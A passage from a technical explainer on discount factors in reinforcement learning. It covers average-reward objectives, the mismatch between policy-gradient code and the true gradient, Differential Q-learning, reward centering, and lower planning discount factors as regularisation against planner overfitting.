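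To choose γ this way, the learner must know H, or a reliable upper limit on it, before collecting any data. If the assumed H is too small, the horizon may be too short and the guarantee no longer holds. The follow-up paper, *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024), extends the approach to problems where the highest gain can depend on the state. It describes the need for prior knowledge as a limitation of its own and all earlier results, and leaves open whether a learner can reach the same rate without it.

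## Should tasks that never end be discounted at all?

A discounted method can find a policy with the highest gain only if γ is above a threshold that depends on unknown details of the problem. Naik and colleagues want to drop discounting from continuing tasks altogether, partly because a suitable γ is hard to find. They also argue that once an agent represents its policy with a neural network or some other limited formula, discounting no longer defines a best policy.

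### When no policy is best in every state

In a continuing task, a policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. Comparing policies this way gives only a partial order, because two policies can each have the higher value in some states, and then neither ranks above the other.

With a table, it doesn't matter that some policies can't be ranked against each other. The agent can choose its action in each state separately, so it can combine the best parts of different policies, and there is always a policy that is best in every state. With function approximation, the agent can't choose each action separately, because the parameters that set the action in one state also affect other states. The agent usually can't represent the best policy, and among the policies it can represent, there may be none that is best in every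 state.

Suppose a kiosk alternates between day and night shifts for ever, and a program chooses one product to stock for each shift. Coffee earns 10 by day and nothing at night. Soup earns 9.5 at night and nothing by day. The program's inputs do not include the time, so it has to treat every shift alike. With γ at 0.9, its two simplest policies have these values:

| Policy | Value from a day shift | Value from a night shift | Gain |
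|---|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 52.6 | 47.4 | 5 |
| Always soup | 45.0 | 50.0 | 4.75 |

Always stocking coffee is better starting from a day shift, and always stocking soup is better starting from a night shift, so neither is the best available policy from both states. Choosing at random doesn't help, because stocking coffee more often raises the value from a day shift and lowers it from a night shift. Stocking coffee by day and soup by night would be worth about 97.5 from either state, but the program cannot represent that policy.

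Raising γ above 0.95 would resolve this case, because coffee would then be better from both states. But if soup earned 9.99, γ would have to be above 0.999.

An objective function would avoid the problem by giving each policy a single score. In episodic tasks, the expected total reward per episode is a natural objective. Naik and colleagues consider continuing tasks with function approximation more important, because the world is too large to represent in tables and an agent that learns over a lifetime usually can't return to the start.

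### Averaging values over a policy's own states

One way to give a policy a single score is to average its values across states, weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. The score then reflects the states the agent actually visits.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, work out this average from the Bellman equation, assuming that each policy's long-run shares don't depend on the starting state. Let d(s) be the share of time spent in state s, and let J be the sum of d(s) × V(s) over all states. Averaged with the same weights, the expected reward in the Bellman equation is the gain g. If the probabilities of the current states match the long-run shares, so do those of the next states. The expected value of the next state therefore averages to J, which gives

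J = g + γJ, so J = g/(1 − γ)

In the kiosk, each policy spends half its time in each state, so the average discounted value for coffee is (52.6 + 47.4)/2 = 50, which is 5/0.1. The average for soup is 47.5, which is 4.75/0.1.

Every policy's gain is multiplied by the same 1/(1 − γ), so the policy with the highest gain also has the highest score, whatever the value of γ. The discount factor therefore has no effect on the objective and can only be a setting of the algorithm. Naik and colleagues note that the same is true of any other weights on delay that have a finite sum, which hyperbolic weights do not.

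Q-learning doesn't necessarily maximise the gain at every γ. In the two-choice MDP with γ at 0.8, always going left has a value of 1.49 from state 0 and always going right has a value of 1.22, so Q-learning goes left. But when the values are averaged over the states each policy visits, going left has a value of 1 and going right has a value of 2.

Going left has the higher value in every state. Its average is lower because each average weights states by how often that policy visits them. An agent going right spends most of its time on the way to the reward of 2, in states with values of up to 2.98 that an agent going left never visits. Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value from the current state, and does not maximise an average whose weights change with the policy.

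### Replies to the argument

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, is too strong as a general claim. A designer can make it one by weighting each state's value by the probability of starting there. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective this way for both episodic and continuing tasks. Under this objective, coffee scores higher in the kiosk if the chance of opening with a day shift is above about 26%.

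Naik and colleagues consider this objective and reject it because it gives too much weight to the start of a task that never ends. The agent may never return to its starting states, and the states it meets later may be very different. Under this objective, a kiosk that opened with a night shift would stock soup forever and earn 0.25 less per shift than it would with coffee. This is a good reason to think the objective is wrong for such a kiosk, but it is still an objective that ranks every pair of policies.

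If the kiosk has a 10% chance of closing for good after each shift, the same objective is right. A kiosk whose first shift is at night then earns an average of 50 before it closes if it stocks soup, and 47.4 if it stocks coffee. This task ends, although nobody knows when, so the objection about endless lives does not apply.

Average reward also needs assumptions before it can rank every pair of policies. Suppose a program runs a kiosk in one of two towns and cannot tell which. Always stocking coffee earns an average of 10 per shift in the first town and 0 in the second, while always stocking soup earns 0 in the first and 9.5 in the second. Neither policy is better from both starting points, so average reward gives only a partial order here too.

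Theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming a communicating MDP, as Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) do in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. A communicating MDP can still be multichain, so a policy's gain (its long-run average reward) may depend on the start state, which cannot happen in a unichain MDP.

### What policy-gradient code optimises

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy directly, in the direction that raises an objective fastest. That direction is the objective's gradient. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, the gradient is

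E[Σ γ^t × ∇ log π(A_t | S_t) × Q(S_t, A_t)]

Here π(A_t | S_t) is the probability of the action taken at step t, ∇ log π is the change in parameters that makes this action more likely, and Q is the action's discounted value. The discount factor appears both inside Q, where it reduces the weight of rewards that come long after the action, and outside Q as γ^t, which reduces the weight of decisions made late in the episode.

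Most code keeps the discounting in Q and leaves out the outer γ^t. With γ at 0.99, the full formula would give a decision 500 steps into an episode less than 1% of the weight of the first decision, so the agent would learn very little from it. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) checked eight algorithms in a popular software library. All eight left out the factor, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

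Nota and Thomas proved that the shortened formula is not, in general, the gradient of any function. If it were the gradient of some other sensible objective, the omission would be harmless. In their example, the agent moves from the first state to the second with probability p₁, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state, it has probability p₂ of taking an action that earns a reward of 1. Each probability has its own parameter, and p₁′ and p₂′ are the derivatives with respect to those parameters.

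| Update | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the undiscounted total, p₁p₂ | p₁′p₂ | p₁p₂′ |
| Gradient of the discounted return, γp₁p₂ | γp₁′p₂ | γp₁p₂′ |
| Usual update, without the outer factor | γp₁′p₂ | p₁p₂′ |

The usual update takes one component from each gradient. If it were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of its first component with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to the first. The two derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1.

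An update can be useful without being a gradient, and in this example the update still raises both probabilities. Nota and Thomas therefore built a second example in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent must use the same probabilities in every state, and γ is 0. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second state, action 1 earns −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 and leads to a reward of −100.

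Always choosing action 1 earns a total reward of 99, while always choosing action 2 earns −99. Action 1 is also better if only the first reward matters. But with γ at 0, the usual update uses only the immediate reward in each state and weights both states equally. Action 1's immediate reward is 2 higher in the first state and 4 lower in the second, so training makes action 2 increasingly likely. Nota and Thomas write that long tasks can produce similar failures when γ is 0.99 or higher.

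An October 2026 revision of the paper sets out its limits more carefully. The proof covers updates summed over whole episodes that the agent collects with its current policy, but not everything that complete algorithms add, such as replaying old data or rewarding randomness.

### Later answers to the mismatch

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, treats the usual update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total. The error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the two-state example, the error is (1 − γ)p₁′p₂, all in the first component. The method has the standard guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted total if the training steps shrink at a suitable rate and 1 − γ shrinks at least in proportion to their size. Code that keeps γ fixed does not meet the condition on γ.

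Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed γ, the usual update reaches the best discounted value when the policy is a table with separate parameters for each state. The proof assumes that training can start in any state and that either every episode is sure to end or, in a continuing task, every policy keeps visiting every state. The usual update leaves out γ^t, which changes how much weight each state gets. In a table, this affects the speed of learning but not the final result, because a better action in one state does not require a worse one elsewhere. In the example with the reward of 100, one parameter controls both states, so the weights determine which state the policy favours.

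The kiosk also has a shared parameter, but there the usual update helps. Day and night shifts occur equally often in training, and coffee's advantage of 10 by day outweighs soup's 9.5 at night, so training moves towards coffee, the policy with the higher gain. This holds even if the kiosk opened with a night shift and γ is 0.9. The update points exactly along the gradient of the gain here because the choice of product doesn't affect which shift comes next.

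Wang and colleagues trained neural networks with the usual update and with a corrected one on two small grid tasks and on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that must swing its tip above a target height. The training curves for the two updates generally became more alike as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, networks trained with the usual update could learn faster, although those trained with the corrected one improved faster at first in some settings of one grid task.

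Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) suggest in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that leaving out γ^t may help even when the discounted return is the true objective, because decisions late in an episode give the network more examples from which to learn useful features. They also designed tasks where these examples would mislead the agent, by making the reward change sign after a certain step. The update that includes γ^t did better on those tasks.

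### An algorithm that learns the average reward

An agent can also learn to maximise the gain without any discount factor. In Differential Q-learning, an algorithm by Wan and colleagues, the agent keeps a table Q(s, a) with a value for each action in each state, and a single number R̄, its estimate of the highest gain. After taking action A in state S, it observes the reward R and the next state S′, and calculates an error:

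δ = R − R̄ + (highest Q in S′) − Q(S, A)

It then adds αδ to Q(S, A) and ηαδ to R̄, where α is a small step size and η is a positive constant. Ordinary Q-learning updates Q in the same way, except that it does not subtract R̄ and it multiplies the highest Q in S′ by γ.

In the workshop example, all estimates start at zero, α is 0.1 and η is 1. In the first week the good machine earns 10 and stays good, so the error δ is 10, and both Q(good, run) and R̄ rise to 1. In the second week it earns 10 again but wears out. The error is 10 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 8, which raises both estimates to 1.8. In the third week the owner repairs it, and the error is −2 − 1.8 + 1.8 − 0 = −2, which lowers Q(worn, repair) to −0.2 and R̄ to 1.6.

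With enough experience and shrinking step sizes, R̄ approaches 7.6, the gain of always repairing. The learned value of running a good machine ends up 9.6 above that of repairing a worn one, which matches the difference in bias. The value of running a worn machine ends up 3.6 below that of repairing it, because delaying the repair by a week earns 4 instead of the usual 7.6.

The agent updates R̄ with δ rather than with a plain average of its rewards because it has to explore. An owner who sometimes runs a worn machine to see what happens will earn less than 7.6 a week, so a plain average would be too low. The error δ allows for this, since Q(worn, run) already includes the loss from the delay.

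Wan and colleagues tested a related algorithm, Differential TD-learning, which estimates the gain of a given policy from another policy's data. In the two-choice MDP, the data came from an agent that earned an average of 0.22 per step by going left 90% of the time. The algorithm still correctly estimated that a policy that goes each way half the time earns 0.3 per step.

Differential Q-learning converges if the MDP is communicating, the differences between the true values are unique, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state with broadly similar frequency. The proof applies only to the tabular case. Wan and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their work, because the need for function approximation is much of the reason for studying average reward.

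An older algorithm, RVI Q-learning, subtracts the value of a chosen reference state and action instead of R̄. Wan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a queue with ten servers and customers worth 1, 2, 4 or 8. Differential Q-learning worked well across a wide range of settings. Its reward per step typically rose from about 2.2 to 2.6, where the best possible is nearly 2.7. RVI Q-learning did as well with a good reference, but learned much more slowly with one that the agent rarely visited.

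Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness when using neural networks. They trained a controller to decide when 8 sensors should send updates to 24 users, and the RVI version's results varied greatly with the choice of reference state. A version that kept a running estimate of the gain was much more stable.

### Reward centering

*Reward Centering* (2024), a later paper by Naik and others, keeps γ but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. In the workshop with γ at 0.99, always repairing has a value of 761.9 when the machine is good and 752.3 when it is worn. Both values include 7.6/(1 − γ) = 760, which doesn't help the agent choose an action because it is the same in both states. A 1% error in either value is almost as large as the 9.6 difference between them. If the agent subtracts the average reward of 7.6 from each reward, the values become 1.9 and −7.7.

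The common part grows without limit as γ approaches 1, which is why *Reward Centering* finds the largest benefits at high values of γ.

Centering does not turn a discounted method into an average-reward one. In a continuing task, subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a Q-learning agent with γ at 0.8 still goes left in the two-choice MDP. Centering does let a designer set γ closer to 1 before the values become too large to learn accurately.

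The simplest way to estimate the average is with a moving average of recent rewards. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) instead used an extension of the method by Wan and colleagues, in which the error δ also updates the estimate. It added centering to several deep reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on Atari games and simulated robots. For the robots, it reports an average improvement of 10.76% in reward per step over the same algorithms without centering. Both versions use discounting, so the result does not show whether removing γ would do better.

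*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) compares average reward with discounting on tasks whose goals concern endless behaviour, such as visiting a certain place again and again. A small automaton tracks progress towards the goal, and the agent's state includes the automaton's state. Differential Q-learning reliably found optimal policies without ever resetting the environment, while earlier methods based on discounting sometimes failed.

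Those failures are weak evidence against discounting itself. Adding an automaton to a communicating MDP can create states from which the agent cannot return, and Kazemi and colleagues attribute the failures to this. Their method uses a redesigned automaton that always allows the agent to return. When the experiments allowed resets, the average-reward method was competitive in training time.

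## Why can a discount factor that is too low give a better policy when data are scarce?

An agent with little experience estimates some transition probabilities badly, and the further ahead it plans, the more it relies on those estimates. Planning with a γ below the evaluation discount factor undervalues late rewards, but it also reduces the effect of model errors. When data are scarce, the second effect can outweigh the first and give a better policy.

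### How a planner overfits

Suppose an owner has a machine that earns 1 a week forever. The owner can swap it once for a used machine of one of ten makes. The owner earns nothing in the week of the swap. After that, a sound machine earns 2 a week forever and a faulty one earns nothing. A used machine of any make has a 30% chance of being sound, but the owner knows only how five earlier sales of each make turned out.

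The simplest way to use such data is certainty equivalence: estimate a model from the data, then plan as if it were exact. If three of the five machines of some make were sound, the planner assumes that another machine of that make has a 60% chance of being sound. If the estimated chance is p, swapping is worth 2γp/(1 − γ) and keeping the old machine is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the planner swaps if any make has p above 1/(2γ).

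| Planning gamma | Sound machines needed among five sales | Chance that at least one make qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2.4% |

If the owner judges policies with γ = 0.99, the true value of keeping the machine is 100 and the true value of swapping it is 59.4. Jiang and colleagues define planning loss as the largest shortfall from the best policy, so the loss is 40.6 if the planner swaps and 0 if it doesn't. A planner that uses γ = 0.99 wrongly swaps 83% of the time, and one that uses 0.6 almost never does.

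The planner goes wrong so often because it picks the make with the highest estimate, which is usually an overestimate. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues call this "planner overfitting" in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A longer horizon makes this overfitting worse. An estimate of 60% instead of 30% inflates the value of swapping by 59% of the value of keeping when γ is 0.99, but by only 36% when γ is 0.6.

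With 50 sales of each make, the chance of a mistaken swap at γ = 0.99 falls to about 1%. More data cannot, however, prevent the mistakes caused by a low γ. If one make were sound 80% of the time, swapping to it would be worth 158, but a planner with γ = 0.6 would keep the old machine even if given the exact probabilities.

### Counting the policies that could be optimal

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect by counting the policies a planner could return. When the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not, a planner using a given γ can only return a policy that is optimal for that γ under some choice of transition probabilities, whatever the data. If there are few such policies, the planner can fit little of the noise in the data.

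At γ = 0 the set contains a single policy, because only immediate rewards count (assuming no state has a tie for the highest one). As γ rises, the set can gain policies but never loses any. If the best available reward is not the same in every state, then at a high enough γ the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Jiang and colleagues describe this as "almost all" policies, but with ten states and two actions the bound guarantees only 256 of 1,024, or a quarter.

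To show that the set never loses a policy, they start with a policy that is optimal at γ and look for transition probabilities that make it optimal at a higher value, γ′. They add a self-loop to every state. At each step the agent stays where it is with probability α, whatever action it takes, and otherwise moves as before. If

α = (1 − γ/γ′)/(1 − γ)

then every policy's value in every state is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′) times what it was, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the workshop from earlier sections, always repairing is optimal at γ = 0.8, with values of 40 and 30. For γ′ = 0.9, the formula gives an α of 5/9, and the values double to 80 and 60. The self-loops slow the process down, and the higher γ exactly makes up for the delay.

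The proof that the set becomes large uses more extreme transitions. Two states are permanent, meaning that the agent stays forever once it reaches either of them. One is the state with the highest reward, and the other has a lower best reward. In each remaining state, one arbitrarily chosen action leads to the better permanent state and every other action leads to the worse one. With γ close enough to 1, the permanent difference in reward outweighs any immediate one, so the chosen actions are optimal. Any action can be chosen in each of the |S|−2 remaining states, which gives |A|^(|S|−2) policies.

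This proof doesn't show how fast the set grows as γ rises. If nearly all the growth happened at one value of γ, the discount factor would be a poor way to control overfitting. To measure this growth, Arumugam and colleagues fixed the rewards in random ten-state problems and drew random transition probabilities until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The number of policies they found grew gradually with γ, and their fitted curve rises from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at 0.99. The full count must be far higher, because random draws rarely produce transitions as extreme as those in the construction with two permanent states. At γ = 0.99, that construction works if the two states' rewards differ by more than about 0.01, so the set almost always has at least 256 members.

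### A bound on the planning loss

Jiang and colleagues then prove a limit on the planning loss. Let R be the largest reward, n the number of samples for each pair of state and action, and |Π| the number of policies in the set. If no reward is negative, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is no more than the sum of two terms:

discount term = R × (1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ))

model term = (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2 × |S| × |A| × |Π|/δ)/(2n))

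γ_eval is the discount factor used for evaluation, and γ is the one used for planning. The discount term bounds how much a policy's value can change when γ falls, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The model term bounds the loss from planning with the wrong probabilities. It grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate.

The model term bounds the loss from planning with an estimated model. In that model, the planner's policy is at least as good as the true best policy, so it can be worse in reality only if the model's estimate is too high for the planner's policy or too low for the best one. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error in any policy's value. That error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest single-step error, because the same error can recur at every later step. The single-step error is the difference between the average value of n sampled next states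 and the true average. These values range from 0 to R/(1 − γ), so Hoeffding's inequality gives an error proportional to R/(1 − γ) and to 1/√n. The bound must hold for every state, action and policy in the set at once, so their number appears inside the logarithm.

In a problem with ten states, two actions, 20 samples per state-action pair and a largest reward of 1, let γ_eval be 0.99 and δ be 0.05. If the planning γ is 0.9 and all 1,024 policies are counted, the discount term is 90 and the model term is about 117. Their sum of about 207 is uninformative as a bound, because no policy is worth more than 100 and so no loss can exceed 100.

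Both terms can be far too large. The model term represents a difference between two values at γ = 0.9, neither of which can exceed 10. The discount term is large even when both discount factors lead to the same policy. In the workshop, always repairing is optimal at both 0.8 and 0.9, so planning at 0.8 with the true model loses no value. Yet the discount term is 60 once we add 2 to every reward so that none is negative.

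The number of policies also has little effect on the formula. With one policy in the set instead of 1,024, the model term would still be 82, even though a planner with only one policy to choose from can't lose anything by using the wrong model. Most of the growth with γ comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)² rather than from the policy count, which the explanation relies on.

For a fixed policy count, the bound is lowest where 1 − γ is four times the square root in the model term, or at γ = 0 if that would be more than 1. The table uses the same example with different amounts of data:

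| Samples per state and action | Gamma with the lowest bound | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 85 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 52 |

The bound correctly predicts that the best planning γ rises with the amount of data, but its values are no use for choosing γ. Arumugam and colleagues plotted the bound for similar problems and also found that it is lowest at the full γ of 0.99 only with more than about 900,000 samples. They report that γ = 0 gives the lowest bound below 50,000 samples, but the formula gives a limit near 100.

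Counting policies works only if the rewards are known. If the learner has to estimate them too, any policy could be optimal at any γ. For this case, Jiang and colleagues prove a different bound, which uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely the values of different policies can match random noise in the sampled data. This complexity rose steadily with γ in 10,000 random MDPs, but they did not prove that it always does.

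### What happened in random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and γ_eval was 0.99. For each MDP they generated 1,000 data sets of each size, from 5 to 50 trajectories. Each trajectory was ten steps of random actions, so the data sets averaged from 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair. They estimated both rewards and transition probabilities from each data set, then planned with γ from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and with γ at 0.99.

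The planning loss was high for a planner that ignored the future, lowest at an intermediate γ, and higher again at 0.99. With more trajectories, the losses fell and the best γ rose. The best γ, averaged over all the problems, stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. The amount of data and the best γ were also positively related in almost every individual MDP, so the trend is not just a product of averaging.

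A separate experiment with known rewards and 2 to 20 samples per state and action compared the planner's policy in its estimated model and in the true one. Raising γ always improved the result in the estimated model, but beyond some point it made the result in the true model worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

The average best γ of 0.4 to 0.65 needs careful interpretation because Jiang and colleagues picked a value at random when several tied for the lowest loss. Neighbouring values of γ often produce the same policy, so these random picks pull the average towards the middle of the range. The U-shaped curves do not have this problem because they show the loss at each γ.

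The effect also appears when the model is exact but the planner can only sample it. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a method that simulates many possible futures from the current state, on RockSample, a benchmark whose episodes last hundreds of steps. They varied the maximum number of steps in each simulation instead of γ. With 5,000 simulations per decision, the planner collected the most reward when this limit was fairly low. The best limit was higher with 20,000 simulations and higher still with 100,000.

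In practice, nobody can calculate the best γ directly, because the planning loss depends on the true model, which is unknown. Jiang and colleagues tried threefold cross-validation, which splits the recorded transitions into three parts. For each part, the planner builds a model from the other two and plans with every candidate γ. It then scores each policy in a model built from the part left out, using the evaluation discount factor. On 10,000 random MDPs, choosing γ this way came close to the best fixed value at every data size, while fixed values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did badly at some data size. Cross-validation can still choose a poor γ when the left-out part is small, because a model built from a few transitions looks less random than the true one, and a short-sighted policy may look good in it.

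### Is overfitting really the cause?

If overfitting explains these results, other ways of restricting the planner should help too. Arumugam and colleagues first repeated the random-MDP experiment and found the same U-shape. They then kept γ at 0.99 and made the planner assume that the agent would take a random action with a fixed probability. A moderate probability gave the lowest loss, and the best probability fell as data increased. But they note that random actions make distant states harder to predict, so this may just be another way of shortening the horizon.

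Their test on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, separates the two explanations better. They learned a model of the spacecraft from 40,000 recorded episodes and trained neural-network policies of different sizes in that model. Larger networks kept scoring higher in the learned model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they did worse in the actual simulator. This comparison did not vary the horizon.

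The best γ depends on the quality of the model as well as the quantity of data. In *POMRL* (2022), a planner combined its data with prior knowledge of the true transition probabilities. Giving that knowledge more weight lowered the planning loss and raised the best γ, just as more samples did.

### Tetris and errors from approximation

A low γ can also help when data are plentiful. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008), Petrik and Scherrer reported results from Tetris, where a line counts the same whenever the player clears it, so the natural evaluation discount factor is 1. They used approximate value iteration, which replaces the table of values with a formula based on features of the board. The errors in the learned values come from this formula, which cannot represent the true values exactly. Training with γ at 1 led to about 4,000 cleared lines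 per game, while training with γ between 0.84 and 0.88 led to more than 20,000.

Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into a discount error and an approximation error. Their bound on the discount error is the same as the discount term above. If each round of value iteration adds an error that is a fixed fraction of the largest possible value, the standard bound on the approximation error is a multiple of γ/(1 − γ)³. With γ_eval at 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, the sum of the two bounds is lowest at a planning γ of about 0.77.

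They then argue that this does not fully explain the Tetris result. No policy's value grows faster than 1/(1 − γ), so the true approximation error can't grow faster than that either, and the cubic formula increasingly overstates it as γ approaches 1. Lowering γ may therefore reduce the error much less than the formula implies. The same objection applies to the model term of Jiang and colleagues, which grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

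Petrik and Scherrer's alternative explanation is that Tetris gives rewards only occasionally, whereas approximation errors enter at every step. The board is ten squares wide and a piece covers four, so a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. Lowering γ should then remove more error than reward. However, their calculation, which uses 0.99 in place of the true γ, predicts an improvement at 0.89 or below only if the approximation error is at least 0.4/(1 − γ). This condition is demanding because 0.4 lines per piece is also the fastest rate at which anyone can clear lines. The theory only partly explains the clear gain in Tetris. They recommend trying a range of discount factors in practice.

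### Which problems favour a short horizon

Lefebvre and Durand criticise the earlier bounds as loose because they ignore the structure of the MDP. They use two measures from Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, which studies planning with an exact model. The value-function variation, κ, is the largest difference between the values of two states under the optimal policy. The action variation is the most that the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It adds up the absolute differences in probability, so it lies between 0 and 2. If d is half the action variation, the loss from planning with a lower γ in the true model is at most

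κ × d × (γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval) × (1 − γ_eval × (1 − d)))

In the workshop example, an owner who judges policies at γ = 0.8 but plans at γ = 0.5 never repairs the machine and loses 10. At γ = 0.5 the two states are worth 17.6 and 8, so κ is 9.6. Repairing a worn machine always leads to a good one and running it never does, so d is 1. The formula gives 14.4, which is much closer to the actual loss than the 36 given by the discount term of the older bound.

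Lefebvre and Durand tighten the formula further by measuring the action variation only in states where the two policies choose different actions, so the limit is correctly zero when both discount factors lead to the same policy.

Lefebvre and Durand also bound the loss from using the wrong model. Their complete bound multiplies the model's own loss, measured at the planning γ, by (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B), where γ_B is the Blackwell discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and γ_B at 0.99, this factor is 10, and the older bound doesn't have it. They show in an appendix that the new bound is therefore tighter only if the model is accurate enough, although this was the case in most of the random MDPs they sampled. Calculating the bound also requires the true model, so it is more useful for recognising suitable problems than for choosing γ.

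A short horizon does little harm when actions barely affect which state comes next, or when all states are about equally valuable. The earlier example of choosing advertisements for unrelated visitors is an extreme case, with an action variation of zero. In a long maze with one reward at the exit, however, each step affects where the agent can go next, and the reward may lie entirely beyond a short planning horizon.

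Random MDPs are closer to the advertisements because their transitions scatter the agent widely, so the effects of a bad choice soon fade. In Lefebvre and Durand's random problems, planning with a low γ in the true model lost only a few per cent of the value on average, even at γ = 0. Jiang and colleagues used problems with a similar design, so the low values of γ that worked best there probably don't carry over to tasks with long chains of necessary steps.

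Lefebvre and Durand also argue that short horizons suit agents that can't observe the full state. They took 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and merged states until the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. With all states merged into one, the agent's actions can no longer change what it observes, so a γ of 0 is enough. Planning with a γ above the Blackwell discount factor never improves the policy, even with a perfect model, but it makes the values more sensitive to errors.

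They then trained neural networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, adding noise to the sensor readings. Without noise, the highest γ, 0.98, worked best. With moderate noise, some lower values did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task at any γ. These results give the theory only limited support, because each setting had only ten agents and noise can disrupt neural network training in other ways.

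A single γ for the whole problem may also be too crude. Lefebvre and Durand point out that a few states can make the Blackwell discount factor very high, and suggest research into discount factors that differ between states. Similarly, *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and people's preferences, lowers γ only for the data points whose value estimates vary most, on the assumption that the learned reward is too high there.

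## What does a lower discount factor regularise, and when does it do harm?

Regularisation changes a learning method so that it fits less of the noise in its data, usually by pulling its estimates towards something simpler. Discount regularisation does this by deliberately using a planning γ below the evaluation discount factor, without adding an explicit penalty. For an agent that learns values directly, a lower γ has the same effect as a penalty on large value estimates. For an agent that plans with an estimated model, it has the same effect as assuming that all actions have partly the same consequences. In both cases the pull is as strong where data are plentiful as where they are scarce, which causes much of the harm.

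### A penalty on large value estimates

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the values of a policy from recorded transitions, without a model. For each transition from state s to state s′ with reward r, the simplest version compares the current estimate V(s) with r + γV(s′) and moves V(s) a small step towards it:

change in V(s) = α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

where α is the step size. If a neural network supplies the estimates, the algorithm changes the network's parameters in the direction that moves V(s) this way.

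Amit and colleagues rewrite the bracket to show what happens when γ is lower than the evaluation discount factor, γ_eval. They take out a factor of γ/γ_eval and then split the last term in two:

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γ_eval) × [(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V(s)]

The first three terms in the square brackets are the ordinary TD error at γ_eval, with every reward multiplied by γ_eval/γ. The last term is the step that gradient descent would take to reduce a penalty of

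λ × V(s)², where λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ)

So each update with the lower γ is identical to an update at γ_eval with a smaller step size, larger rewards and this penalty. Multiplying all rewards by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, so the penalty is the only real difference.

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9, for example, has the same effect as keeping it at 0.99, multiplying rewards by 1.1 and adding a penalty with a λ of 0.05. If a state earns 1 at every step forever, the larger rewards alone would give it a value of 110 at a γ of 0.99. The penalty reduces this to 10, the state's value at a γ of 0.9 with the original rewards.

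### Comparison with an L2 penalty

The usual penalty in machine learning is the L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared model parameters. In a neural network, it shrinks the weights regardless of what the data contain. Lowering γ instead penalises the network's outputs, and only in states that appear in the data.

When values are stored in a table, each parameter is the value of one state, so the penalty from a lower γ coincides with an L2 penalty if all states are equally common. Suppose instead that 90% of the transitions start in state A and 10% in state B. Amit and colleagues point out that a lower γ then penalises B less, because the algorithm applies the penalty only when it processes a transition from B. But the TD errors for B are rarer in the same proportion, so the penalty is equally strong in both states relative to the data. An L2 penalty with the same coefficient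 for both states would be nine times as strong for B as for A, relative to the data. The stronger penalty on B is usually preferable, because the estimate for B rests on less evidence.

This difference had little effect in their tabular experiments. They generated 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids, recorded 50-step trajectories of random moves and estimated values for a γ_eval of 0.99. With few trajectories, lowering γ brought the estimates much closer to the true values, and an L2 penalty at the full γ helped about as much. In a separate test where the agent used its estimates to improve its policy, combining the two worked considerably better than either alone.

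They also predicted that a lower γ would help less when the data were unevenly spread across states. This held in data sets of 400 transitions, but the benefit of the L2 penalty fell in the same way, so the test does not show that the weighting by visits caused the drop.

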